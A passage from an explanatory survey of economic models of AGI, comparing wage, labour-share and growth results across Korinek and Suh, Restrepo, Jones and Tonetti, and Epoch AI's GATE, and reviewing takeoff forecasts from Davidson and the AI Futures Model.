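The baseline lets firms move capital freely between tasks, as if a warehouse could become a data centre overnight. Korinek and Suh drop this assumption in a further extension, where each task needs its own kind of capital. If AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of tasks, nobody yet owns the computers to do them, so people keep doing the work for a while and computers earn very high returns. As firms add computers, wages fall until people have left those tasks. Wages then recover as more computers make the remaining human work more valuable. AGI could therefore exist for some time before it had its full effect on wages.

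Pay would also fall unevenly. In a version of the model where workers differ in the hardest task they can do, machines replace the least skilled first. A shrinking group of the most skilled workers can earn more and more, while everyone else earns what a machine earns.

### Pay as the price of compute

*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) centers on the gap between having AGI and having enough computers to use it. It assumes that AI becomes able to do every type of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the economy's total compute grows without limit. The model takes both as given, so saving and investment can't change either.

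Restrepo divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, meaning that output can't grow without limit unless either this work or its value does too. His candidates include producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. Accessory work, such as the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, can stay fixed while the economy grows.

Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may go on doing it alongside them. If one kind were done only by people, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until it was worth using compute to do it. Some accessory work may stay entirely human because so many workers are available that automating it would waste compute.

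Take the case where all work is a bottleneck. Output then settles into

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\right)$$

where $Q$ is total compute, $H_s$ is the number of workers with skill $s$, and $c_s$ is the compute needed to replace one of them in the most compute-hungry work they can do. Here $A$ is the output from one unit of compute. A worker earns $A c_s$, the value of the compute that he or she saves. People who do only accessory work earn less than that.

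In this formula, $Q$ grows and people's contribution doesn't, so labour's share of income falls towards zero even though wages stay constant. Restrepo puts a human brain at roughly $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second and all the world's computers at $10^{21}$. For 8 billion people, compute would have to double about 13 to 23 times to match their combined brainpower, at which point labour's share would be half. This estimate is rough because the formula describes an economy that already has enough compute to do all the bottleneck work, but it shows how long labour could keep most of the income after AI had learned every job.

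In a part of his analysis that he labels preliminary, Restrepo finds that wages during the transition to AGI depend on whether compute or AI's abilities limit automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages never fall, although some groups' wages can fall for a time. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for AI to learn each task, wages can drop suddenly when it learns one. Korinek and Suh's baseline is close to the second case.

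He also lets AI do science. Output then grows at $g_Q(1 + 1/\beta)$, where $g_Q$ is the growth rate of compute and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 30% a year and $\beta$ is 3, output grows by 40% a year, and his output equation implies that wages grow by 10%. Growth does not explode, because extra output is not invested in more compute. The explosion in Proposition 11 occurs because extra output is invested in more capital, which raises output further.

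### Why one model's workers gain and the other's lose

Restrepo proves that total wages are higher with AGI than before it, which appears to contradict Korinek and Suh. He argues that AGI can't make workers poorer as a group because they could always move to a zone without AGI and work as they did before. If 1% of them moved, they would earn their old wages. An efficient economy can't gain from this move, so they must already earn at least that much.

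The two results are consistent because they define the economy "before" AGI differently. Restrepo's pre-AGI economy has no compute, and labour is its only input. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage in an economy without machines is 0.5, the same as after full automation. The model's starting wage of 1.40 is higher because it includes a premium for work that machines can't yet do.

A zone without AGI wouldn't preserve that premium. To continue as before, each worker would need 4.6 units of capital, and would produce 2.14 units of output a year with it. After full automation, that capital can earn 2.30 units a year elsewhere, so the zone's output wouldn't cover the cost of its capital and would leave nothing for wages. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if AGI uses a finite resource that workers also need, and capital is such a resource at any given moment.

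Wages can still end up well above their level in an economy without machines if some work is much harder to automate than the rest. Suppose a unit of output takes one hour each of two jobs, so a worker without machines produces half a unit an hour. If AI needs 1 unit of compute to replace an hour of work in the first job and 9 in the second, it needs 10 to produce a unit of output. A worker who does the second job saves 9 units of compute an hour and so earns 0.9 units of output. If AI needs 5 units of compute for each job, the worker earns 0.5, the same as without machines. Korinek and Suh assume machines are equally good at every task they can do, so workers in their model gain nothing from choosing the right job.

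### How much the last human tasks hold back growth

Both models have rapid growth after full automation. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that machines may one day perform every task, but argues that growth won't speed up much until they have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit overall output. A desktop computer has about 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near that much more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from Jones's essay that AI's effect on growth will be modest over the medium term. This conclusion is about growth before AGI, so it is compatible with explosive growth afterwards.

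Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the argument. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share $s$ of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If the tasks are half of all paid work, about a third of GDP, output rises by less than a fifth with their preferred elasticity of 0.3. It rises by 50% with Korinek and Suh's 0.5 and more than triples with 0.75. A fairly small disagreement about this parameter makes an enormous difference to what AI can do for the economy before it is able to do everything.

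The full model derives the pace of automation from research and costs instead of assuming a date, but it still assumes a limit on how good machines can become at the hardest tasks. If machines can eventually do every task, capital receives all income and growth explodes. If people always keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. Labour's share of income then rises towards 100%, because machine work becomes so cheap that almost all spending goes on the tasks machines can't do. This is the opposite of Restrepo's result, which assumes that AI can do all essential work at a finite cost. In an intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and capital's share of income settles at about 36%.

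How fast income grows depends on how fast machines improve. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in US private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each does. If this continues in the intermediate case, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some tasks. That run starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so it is more useful as an extreme case than as a forecast.

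The estimate of 3.6 points also depends heavily on the pace of past automation. Jones and Tonetti measured that pace by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks and judge when machines took them over. If the true pace was half of ChatGPT's figure, the 3.6 points drop to 0.1.

Weak links explain only part of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists, though Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of it to them. Jones and Tonetti use the same elasticity in both runs but get a barely visible acceleration in one and an explosion in the other.

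### Two challenges to the fall in wages

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. In their model, as in Korinek and Suh's, wages rise with automation up to a point and then fall. They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries haven't reached that point, so further automation should raise wages there. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply that, if capital stays fixed, wages peak when labour receives about 71% of income. Labour's share in their model starts at 66%, so wages are already past the peak. The disagreement is about whether today's economies have passed the peak, and Autor and Kausik's result doesn't rule out a fall in wages under full automation.

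The other challenge depends on whose pay we average. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) treats a job as a bundle of tasks that stays with a person as long as at least one task needs a human. As automation nears completion, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs remain. But in their benchmark case, automation cuts income and jobs in the same proportion, so it doesn't by itself lower average pay in the surviving jobs. That average can rise if AI makes the remaining workers more productive. Unlike Korinek and Suh's single wage, which covers everyone, it leaves out people who have lost their jobs.

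Edhan and Hellman also find that adding more artificial labour lowers labour income if the artificial labour substitutes easily for people, and raises labour income if it substitutes poorly.

### What holds across the models

A falling labour share is a much more secure prediction than a wage collapse. Labour's share of income falls towards zero in every model here in which machines can do all essential work and people keep building more of them. Wages can fall, stay flat or rise, depending on productivity, the supply of capital and the wage we compare them with. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* reaches the same conclusion about labour's share. In its account, the income goes to the owners of compute and robots because the hardware grows more slowly than the software that runs on it.

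The date AGI arrives mostly determines when its economic effects happen. In Korinek and Suh's baseline, it doesn't change the long-run wage or growth rate.

| Model and case | Growth | Wages | Labour share | Does the result depend on the date of AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | Rises towards 18% a year | Fall to 0.5 | Falls to zero | Timing does; end state doesn't |
| Korinek and Suh, fixed factor | Eventually stops | Fall to 0.14 | Falls close to zero | No; happens even without AGI |
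| Korinek and Suh, automated research | Explodes | Rise without limit | Falls | No; partial automation can be enough |
| Korinek and Suh, wage-maximising pace | Approaches 18% a year from below | Growth approaches 18% a year | Falls slowly to zero | Only through when the limit starts to matter |
| Restrepo, production only | Same as compute | Settle at the value of the compute saved | Falls to zero | Timing does; end state doesn't |
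| Restrepo, with AI science | Faster than compute | Rise with technology | Falls to zero | Timing does; long-run growth doesn't |
| Jones and Tonetti, all tasks automated | Explodes | Not reported | Falls to zero | The model computes the date |
| Jones and Tonetti, 3% of tasks stay human | Rises, then falls to about 0.5% a year | Eventually grow at about 0.5% a year | Rises to 100% | AGI never arrives |
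| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15% a year by 2030 | Cognitive jobs 11.5% below the path without AI, others 34% above | Falls from 60% to 45% | No AGI; depends on the assumed pace of AI to 2030 |
| Edhan and Hellman, near full automation | No single rate | Can hold or rise in surviving jobs | Depends on how far AI augments workers | No; depends on the extent of automation |

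## Working through a model that derives the date: GATE

In *GATE*, Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, investment can make machines able to do harder tasks, which it can't in Korinek and Suh's model. Money spent on AI buys chips and research, which allow training of AI that can do more tasks. Automating those tasks adds to output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Full automation arrives in the year this loop has produced enough training compute to cross the threshold.

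Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025 as a paper and an online version whose settings anyone can change. The numbers below come from putting the default settings into the model's equations, except those credited to Epoch AI.

### Dividing up a year's output

World output starts at 110 trillion dollars a year. Each year the social planner divides it five ways:

$$Lc + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K \le Y$$

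Here $Y$ is output, $L$ is the number of people and $c$ is what each of them consumes. The rest is investment: $I_Q$ in chips, $I_H$ in research on better hardware, $I_S$ in research on better software, and $I_K$ in other capital, such as factories. The planner also divides the available computing power between training new AI and running existing AI. All these choices serve one objective:

$$\max \int_0^\infty e^{-(\beta-n)t}\;\frac{c(t)^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}\;dt$$

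The fraction measures how much people benefit from consuming $c$ in year $t$. Risk aversion, $\eta$, and the discount rate, $\beta$, play the same roles as in Korinek and Suh's model, with defaults of 1.45 and 5% a year. Population growth, $n$ (0.25%), offsets a little of the discounting because later consumption reaches more people.

No formula gives the answer, so a computer searches for it. It starts with a guess for every decision over 160 years, adjusts the decisions step by step to raise the total, and reports the first 80 years. The planner therefore accounts for what AI will earn in 2045 when choosing how much to spend in 2025.

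### From money to effective compute

At the start of 2025, one dollar buys chips that perform about $10^{18}$ operations a year. About 30% of the chips wear out annually. Buying many at once is expensive, because chip factories take around two years to build and depend on scarce equipment. If $x$ is the number of new chips in a year relative to the number already in use, the planner pays

$$\frac{(1+2x)^4-1}{8x}$$

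times the list price. Adding as many chips as already exist costs ten times the list price, and adding twice as many costs 39 times. From the default starting stock, raising chip spending a hundredfold, from 200 billion to 20 trillion dollars a year, makes the planner's chip purchases only about four times larger.

Research makes each chip and each operation more useful. For software, the equation is

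$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\,S^{-\phi}\,I_S^{\lambda}\times\frac{\log S^{\max}-\log S}{\log S^{\max}-\log S_0}$$

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency $S$, which starts at $S_0 = 1$. The constant $\theta$ fits the equation to today's rate of progress. The exponent $\lambda$ determines how strongly progress responds to extra spending, and $\phi$ determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. The last fraction slows progress as software approaches a ceiling, $S^{\max}$. Hardware follows the same equation with its own values.

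| | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start of 2025 | 70% a year | 27.5% a year |
| Research spending at the start | 5 billion dollars a year | 100 billion dollars a year |
| Effect of spending, $\lambda$ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| How fast ideas get harder to find, $\phi$ | 0.32 | 0.077 |
| Ceiling, relative to the starting level | $10^4$ | $10^5$ |

With $\lambda$ at 0.14, a thousand times more spending makes software improve only 2.6 times as fast. Epoch AI got this exponent by taking an estimate of 0.4 for the effect of human work on the chess program Stockfish, where the data were best, and multiplying it by 0.35 to convert from work to money. Software also gets harder to improve as it gets better. If spending stays constant, software growth drops from 70% a year to about 25% by the time software is ten times better.

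Effective compute is the chips' operations multiplied by $S$, so a software improvement applies to every chip already in use, but a hardware improvement applies only to chips bought afterwards.

### From training to automated tasks

The effective compute used in training determines which tasks AI can do. AI can also make up for some missing training by working longer on a task. At the default settings, $10^5$ times more computation while running has the same effect as $10^{2.5}$ times more training compute. The full-automation threshold of $10^{36.5}$ applies after this adjustment, so a training run of $10^{34}$ is enough to reach it.

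This narrows the gap between the 2025 training run and the threshold to about 8.3 powers of ten. If training compute grows tenfold a year, it would cross the threshold in spring 2033 instead of late 2035.

Between today's AI and the threshold, the automated share of tasks, $f$, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

$$f = f_0 + (1-f_0)\,\frac{\log_{10} C - (\log_{10} C^{*} - G)}{G}$$

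Here $C$ is training compute after the adjustment, $C^{*}$ is the threshold, and $f_0$ is the 10% share that computers can do at the start. $G$ is the FLOP gap, the distance in powers of ten between AI that starts to matter economically and AI that can do everything. Below the gap, the share stays at $f_0$, and above the threshold, it stays at 100%.

Epoch AI expresses the gap as a fraction of the distance between the 2025 training run and the threshold. The paper's appendix gives a default of 0.55 in its table but 0.52 in its text, and Epoch AI's online documentation uses 0.55. $G$ is therefore about 5.9 powers of ten, or 5.6 if the fraction is 0.52. The default rests on a guess that AI will begin to matter after another decade of growth in training compute, and Epoch AI admits that the evidence is weak.

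| Largest training run, in effective operations | Share of tasks AI can do | Operations a year for one digital worker at the hardest of those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{25}$ (start of 2025) | 10% | $10^{15.9}$ |
| $10^{29}$ | 24% | $10^{22.2}$ |
| $10^{30}$ | 39% | $10^{23.5}$ |
| $10^{31}$ | 55% | $10^{24.9}$ |
| $10^{32}$ | 70% | $10^{26.3}$ |
| $10^{33}$ | 85% | $10^{27.6}$ |
| $10^{34}$ | 100% | $10^{29}$ |

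Nothing new happens until the training run reaches about $10^{28.1}$. From there, each tenfold increase automates another 15% of tasks.

### Digital workers and the return to output

The last column of the table concerns the computing power a digital worker needs. A digital worker is the amount of AI that does as much of a task as one person. The number of digital workers at a task is the computing power the planner gives that task, divided by the amount one digital worker needs for it. The easiest task, for which Epoch AI had machine reading of printed characters in mind, takes each digital worker $10^{15}$ operations a year. The hardest takes $10^{24}$, about 30 times Epoch AI's estimate for a human brain.

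Tasks at the edge of AI's ability need up to $10^5$ times more computation than these minimums, because AI must run longer to make up for missing training. On the day GATE reaches full automation, one digital worker at the hardest task needs $10^{29}$ operations a year, ten times all the computing power available for running AI at the start of 2025. An economy with $10^{34}$ operations a year available for such workers could run only 100,000 of them. AGI thus arrives in GATE well before it can run on little computation, much as in Restrepo's model. Further training reduces the computation needed to the minimum.

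Digital and human workers together supply each automated task, and people alone supply the rest. The tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, a little higher than Korinek and Suh's 0.5. Output is then

$$Y = A\,E^{0.65}K^{0.35}$$

where $E$ is the combined output of all tasks, $K$ is ordinary capital and $A$ is a constant. Suppose digital workers are so plentiful that automated tasks never hold anything up, people move freely into the remaining tasks, and ordinary capital stays fixed. Raising the automated share from 10% to 30% then increases output by 51%. The next fifth of tasks adds 74%, the one after that 132%, and going from 70% to 90% multiplies output by six. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the move from 10% to 30% adds only 26%.

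The planner then has a larger output to divide, and the loop starts again.

### Which part of the date is a result

GATE derives the date when training compute crosses the threshold. That date depends on the planner's patience, the cost of expanding chip production and the returns to research. Epoch AI assumes that the threshold exists, that it lies at a particular value, and that crossing it automates every task, including physical ones. The planner therefore can't learn that the threshold is $10^{39}$ instead, or that automating plumbing requires something other than compute.

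An optional add-on makes the planner uncertain about full automation. In the documentation's example, the planner starts with a 50% belief that automation will stop at half of all tasks, a 30% belief that it will stop at four fifths, and a 20% belief that it will reach all tasks. When AI passes the halfway mark, the planner rules out the first possibility. The documentation then gives the other two 55% and 45%, although the paper's formula would give 60% and 40%. Once AI passes four fifths, the planner is certain of full automation.

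The most optimistic of these beliefs always turns out to be true, so doubt can delay AGI by reducing investment but can't prevent it. Epoch AI chose this because it wanted to study the transition to AGI. Users of the online version can still prevent full automation by removing it from the list of possibilities. If the highest share on the list is 80%, automation stops at 80%. The user sets this limit before the run begins, and no amount of simulated investment can raise it.

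The planner's doubts also leave out the compute needed for full automation, the number that matters most for the date. Every possible path on the list follows the same line from compute to automation until it stops, and only one path reaches 100%. The planner may therefore be unsure whether AI can do everything, but it always knows exactly how much compute that would take if it can. Real investors are unsure about both.

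### What Epoch AI found

When it released *GATE*, Epoch AI reported three early results. Investment in computing power may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. The world economy can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research. During automation, growth runs at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60%.

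Most of the investment comes before AI earns much. The planner moves money out of ordinary capital and into data centres and chip factories because it foresees the gains from automation.

Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025) examined the growth result more closely in *AI and explosive growth redux*. At the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth, requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back more.

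When AI goes from 10% of tasks to 30%, the 51% rise in output means average growth of 23% a year if the change takes two years, but about 4% if it takes ten. GATE's early growth therefore depends heavily on how quickly the planner automates, which depends on how much it invests at the start. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely.

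Epoch AI's documentation calls these numbers "conditional forecasts", not predictions, and recommends the model mainly for studying general patterns. Some results may be mistakes in the computer's search for the best plan, so Epoch AI advises anyone who gets a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether it persists.

### A fifth of world output at once

Epoch AI disclosed one clear failure along with the results. At the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho later gave a larger figure for 2025, $25 trillion or 24% of world output.

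Actual spending is nowhere near this. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, puts the four companies' planned capital spending at about 725 billion dollars. Measured against the model's starting output,

$$\frac{0.725}{110} \approx 0.66\%, \qquad \frac{20\%}{0.66\%} \approx 30$$

so the planner spends about 30 times as much. The comparison is rough. The 725 billion includes warehouses and ordinary servers, and it leaves out other companies and most research. But even if the true total were twice as high, the planner would be spending 15 times as much.

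Foresight accounts for much of the gap. Potlogea and Ho note that the world's workers earn about 50 trillion dollars a year, and AI would capture much of that after full automation. If AI could produce an extra 50 trillion dollars of value each year, spending 25 trillion to bring full automation forward by six months would pay for itself. If the gain were ten years away and the planner discounted it by 5% a year, the spending would have to bring it forward by about ten months. A company's board can't make this calculation with confidence because, unlike the planner, it doesn't know where the threshold is or that crossing it will automate everything.

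Having a single planner matters just as much. In the model's calibration, ordinary capital is worth 450 trillion dollars and loses 6.5% of its value each year, so replacing what is lost takes about 27% of output. To put another 20% into AI, the planner has to cut consumption by more than a quarter, let factories and buildings run down, or do some of both. The planner can do this because it controls the whole economy and collects all the gains. In reality, investors would have to persuade savers to lend them the money, and competitors and customers would get many of the benefits.

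Epoch AI gives a third explanation. The model assumes that AI can replace people in every task without a body, but real automation would also need robots and other equipment. A planner that had to pay for the robots would get less from each dollar spent on chips.

A thirtyfold error in spending causes a smaller error in the date. Buying many chips at once raises their price, so spending 30 times as much buys far fewer than 30 times as many chips. Spending 30 times as much on research makes software improve only about 1.6 times as fast. If everything else in the model is right, the planner still reaches AGI too early, because faster growth compounds over the years.

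### Making the planner more cautious

Epoch AI anticipated some of these problems and built add-ons for them. One deals with research that benefits people who didn't pay for it. When a laboratory discovers a better training method, its rivals learn from it, so the laboratory earns less than the discovery is worth to society and does too little research. The add-on divides research spending by a number, $\xi$ (8 by default), before the planner works out what the research will achieve.

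Potlogea and Ho set $\xi$ at 10 and found that initial investment barely changed. The size of $\lambda$ may be part of the reason. If the program divides spending by 10 and then raises the result to the power 0.14, the apparent return on an extra dollar of research falls by only 28%. The add-on also leaves the return on buying chips untouched. (The formula for this return in the paper seems to lack a division by $\xi$; read literally, it would make research look *more* rewarding.)

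Adding doubt about full automation has a larger effect. Potlogea and Ho had the planner assign a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks. This change and the research add-on together lower initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still more than 20 times the level that the 2026 spending plans imply.

They then also prevented workers from changing tasks. By default, workers move immediately to another task when AI takes over theirs, which eases the shortage of human work. With all three changes, the economy grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

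This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. The planner was uncertain only about whether automation would stop at 30%, so once automation reaches 40%, the planner is certain that full automation will follow and invests accordingly. A harder test would use a planner that stays uncertain about the threshold throughout.

Potlogea and Ho offer other reasons people invest less than the planner, including fear of regulation or taxes, uncertainty about the cost of automating physical work, and a tendency to assume life will go on as normal. They also accept that investors may see flaws in the model. They still think the simulations are some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they would weigh this against the harm AI might do.

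That inference relies heavily on the model's assumptions. The planner's spending is optimal only if compute alone brings full automation at a known threshold, and investors can't be sure that it will. The gap between the planner's spending and actual investment could mean that investors are too cautious or that the assumptions are too generous. Epoch AI's own comment about robots supports the second explanation.

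### Objections to the structure

Epoch AI thanks the economist Ben Golub and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for extensive reviews. In his review, which Epoch AI published, Golub praises the model for separating hardware from software improvements and for including physical limits. He recommends publication but identifies several things that could change the model's conclusions.

His main concern is that the model keeps the elasticity of substitution constant. AI that does routine work may at first make experienced staff more valuable by letting them get more done, but later AI systems may manage or replace them. A single constant can't represent both stages. Epoch AI agrees in the paper that the relation between people and AI will probably be more complex and change over time, and it presents the constant as a simplification.

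This objection is less serious for the date of AGI than for growth. A different elasticity would change output, and therefore how much the planner invests, but it wouldn't move the threshold. New tasks are a bigger problem. Golub's example of a new task is taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed. If people keep finding work that AI hasn't learned to do, the compute needed for full automation may keep rising. Epoch AI left new tasks out because they would make the model much harder to solve and because labour markets weren't its main interest.

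Golub also objects that GATE leaves out taxes, subsidies and other market distortions, which he thinks could have large effects on the timing. Some could speed AI up, since companies that expect the winner to take most of the market may invest too much to get there first. He also doesn't find it obvious that the world does too little AI research, since companies don't bear all the risks they create.

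Epoch AI justifies using a planner on the grounds that it avoids arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. Golub accepts this as a starting point, and notes that sufficiently complete markets would produce the same outcome as the planner, apart from the spillovers from research. But without markets GATE has no prices, so it doesn't calculate wages or interest rates. A forecaster therefore can't use it to work out whether wages collapse before AGI, as they can with Korinek and Suh's much simpler model.

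Some of the most direct challenges to the date come from Epoch AI itself. The paper cites research by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about $10^{28}$ to $10^{31}$ operations. Full automation in GATE requires a training run of $10^{34}$ effective operations. Even with software at its ceiling, where each actual operation counts as $10^4$ effective ones, the run would take $10^{30}$ actual operations, well within that range. The model also assumes that developers never run short of training data. Either problem could delay full automation beyond the date the model predicts, however much the planner spent.

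Other critics think the model is too cautious. Potlogea and Ho report that some AI researchers expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software very quickly without many more chips. GATE can't produce this under realistic conditions, because its research progress depends on how much the planner spends, not on how many AI researchers it can run. With the default values, a hundredfold improvement in software within a year would require about $3,500 trillion in research spending, some 30 times world output, even if ideas didn't get harder to find.

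## Models that derive the date from spending rules and automated research

GATE's planner spends about 30 times as much on AI as companies actually do, because its plan takes into account what full automation will bring. A modeller can avoid this by replacing the planner with a spending rule, a formula that sets AI investment from past trends, revenue or a trigger. The model then runs forward one step at a time, starting each step with the chips and algorithms from the last one and using no information about the future. Because the computer no longer has to search for an optimal plan, the modeller can also represent research in more detail, including research done by AI systems.

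### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson built an early model of this kind at Open Philanthropy, where Cotra had written her report. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) kept her assumption that AI's abilities rise continuously with training compute and better algorithms. He wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that can do a substantial part of human work to AI that can do all of it, a period forecasters call takeoff.

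In this model, the distance to full automation depends on the training requirement and the FLOP gap. The training requirement, which is the model's full-automation threshold, was about $10^{36}$ operations with the algorithms of the time, close to GATE's $10^{36.5}$. The FLOP gap is the increase in training compute needed to go from AI that can do 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can do 100%. Davidson's best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000.

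Spending on AI grows at one rate until AI can do enough work to impress investors, which triggers a faster rate that lasts until spending reaches limits set by the size of the economy. This trigger is a crude substitute for foresight, because the investors react to what AI already does without calculating what it will earn.

The main feedback loop runs through research. As AI can do more tasks, it takes over more of the work of designing chips and improving algorithms. Better chips and algorithms raise effective compute, so the next training run produces AI that can do even more tasks.

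According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from 20% of jobs to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. Effective compute has to grow about 21-fold a year to increase 10,000-fold in three years. The same increase would take about seven years at the 3.6-fold annual rate that Cotra's inputs imply, so rising investment and automated research more than halve the time.

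Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* let readers enter their own parameters on a website. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations for Davidson. His results date from 2023, when hardly anyone had measured how much AI helps AI researchers. Newer models use such measurements, so forecasters should treat the three-year takeoff as a historical result.

### Four milestones short of AGI

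The best-known successor is the *AI Futures Model*, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. The group had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research within a few years. The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

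None of the model's milestones amounts to AGI.

| Milestone | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Every other occupation |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI | Work outside AI research |
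| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Physical work |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks | Physical work |

A company with an automated coder might still need people to decide which experiments to run, and it would certainly still need electricians. Using the model's date for an automated coder as $T$ in Korinek and Suh's equations would therefore place the wage collapse too early.

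### How coding and judgement speed up progress

The AI Futures Model tracks one quantity, the effective compute of the leading developer's best AI. An increase in effective compute lets the AI do a larger share of coding and improves what AI researchers call its research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running.

AI coders and human engineers set up experiments, which also need computing power to run, so writing code ten times faster doesn't by itself make a company's research ten times faster. Better research taste makes each experiment more informative. The experiments improve software efficiency, which raises effective compute and completes the feedback loop.

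Suppose research taste doubles $m$ times each time effective compute doubles, and that the difficulty of further progress doubles $\beta$ times. If $m$ is greater than $\beta$, better taste more than makes up for the rising difficulty, and progress keeps speeding up until it nears physical limits, even with a fixed number of chips. At the launch, Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, chose parameters that gave this a 38% chance.

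The modellers project the number of human staff and the supply of computing power outside the model, so faster research doesn't lead to more chip purchases within it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, contains the main revision. In it, Brendan Halstead notes that the input series date from the previous December and that he has since come to expect more AI investment. The model also leaves out AI's contribution to hardware research, which Davidson's model included.

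### Finding the threshold for an automated coder

To derive a date from effective compute, the modellers need to know how much of it an automated coder requires. They first estimated this using the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete with a given reliability. But nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to be an automated coder, or whether any finite one would be enough.

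In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the threshold, and prefers the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the modellers extrapolate uplift minus 1. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19:

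$$\log_2 19 \approx 4.2 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 4.2 \times 5 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

That puts the automated coder in about May 2028. The full model calculates a final uplift of 32 in the median case, which would add three or four months to this calculation. The evidence for the starting uplift is poor. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because enthusiastic users were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4.

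The third method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. The modellers extend this relationship and guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn. The model uses revenue only to measure how good AI is, so higher revenue doesn't give a simulated company a larger computing budget.

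All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo considers a reason for somewhat more confidence. But they share the model's projections of computing power and its account of research, so a mistake in either would move all three dates in the same direction.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later, new evidence brought the dates much closer.

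The evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, quotes its main estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a 90% increase, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

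Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. They therefore discarded the simulated futures that didn't match this speed-up and looked at the rest.

| Forecast | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
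| Model runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Median February 2027 |
| Extrapolation of research taste, November | Superhuman AI researcher | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of self-reported labour uplift, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Mid-2028 |
| All the forecasters' own judgement, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| All the forecasters' own judgement, November | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

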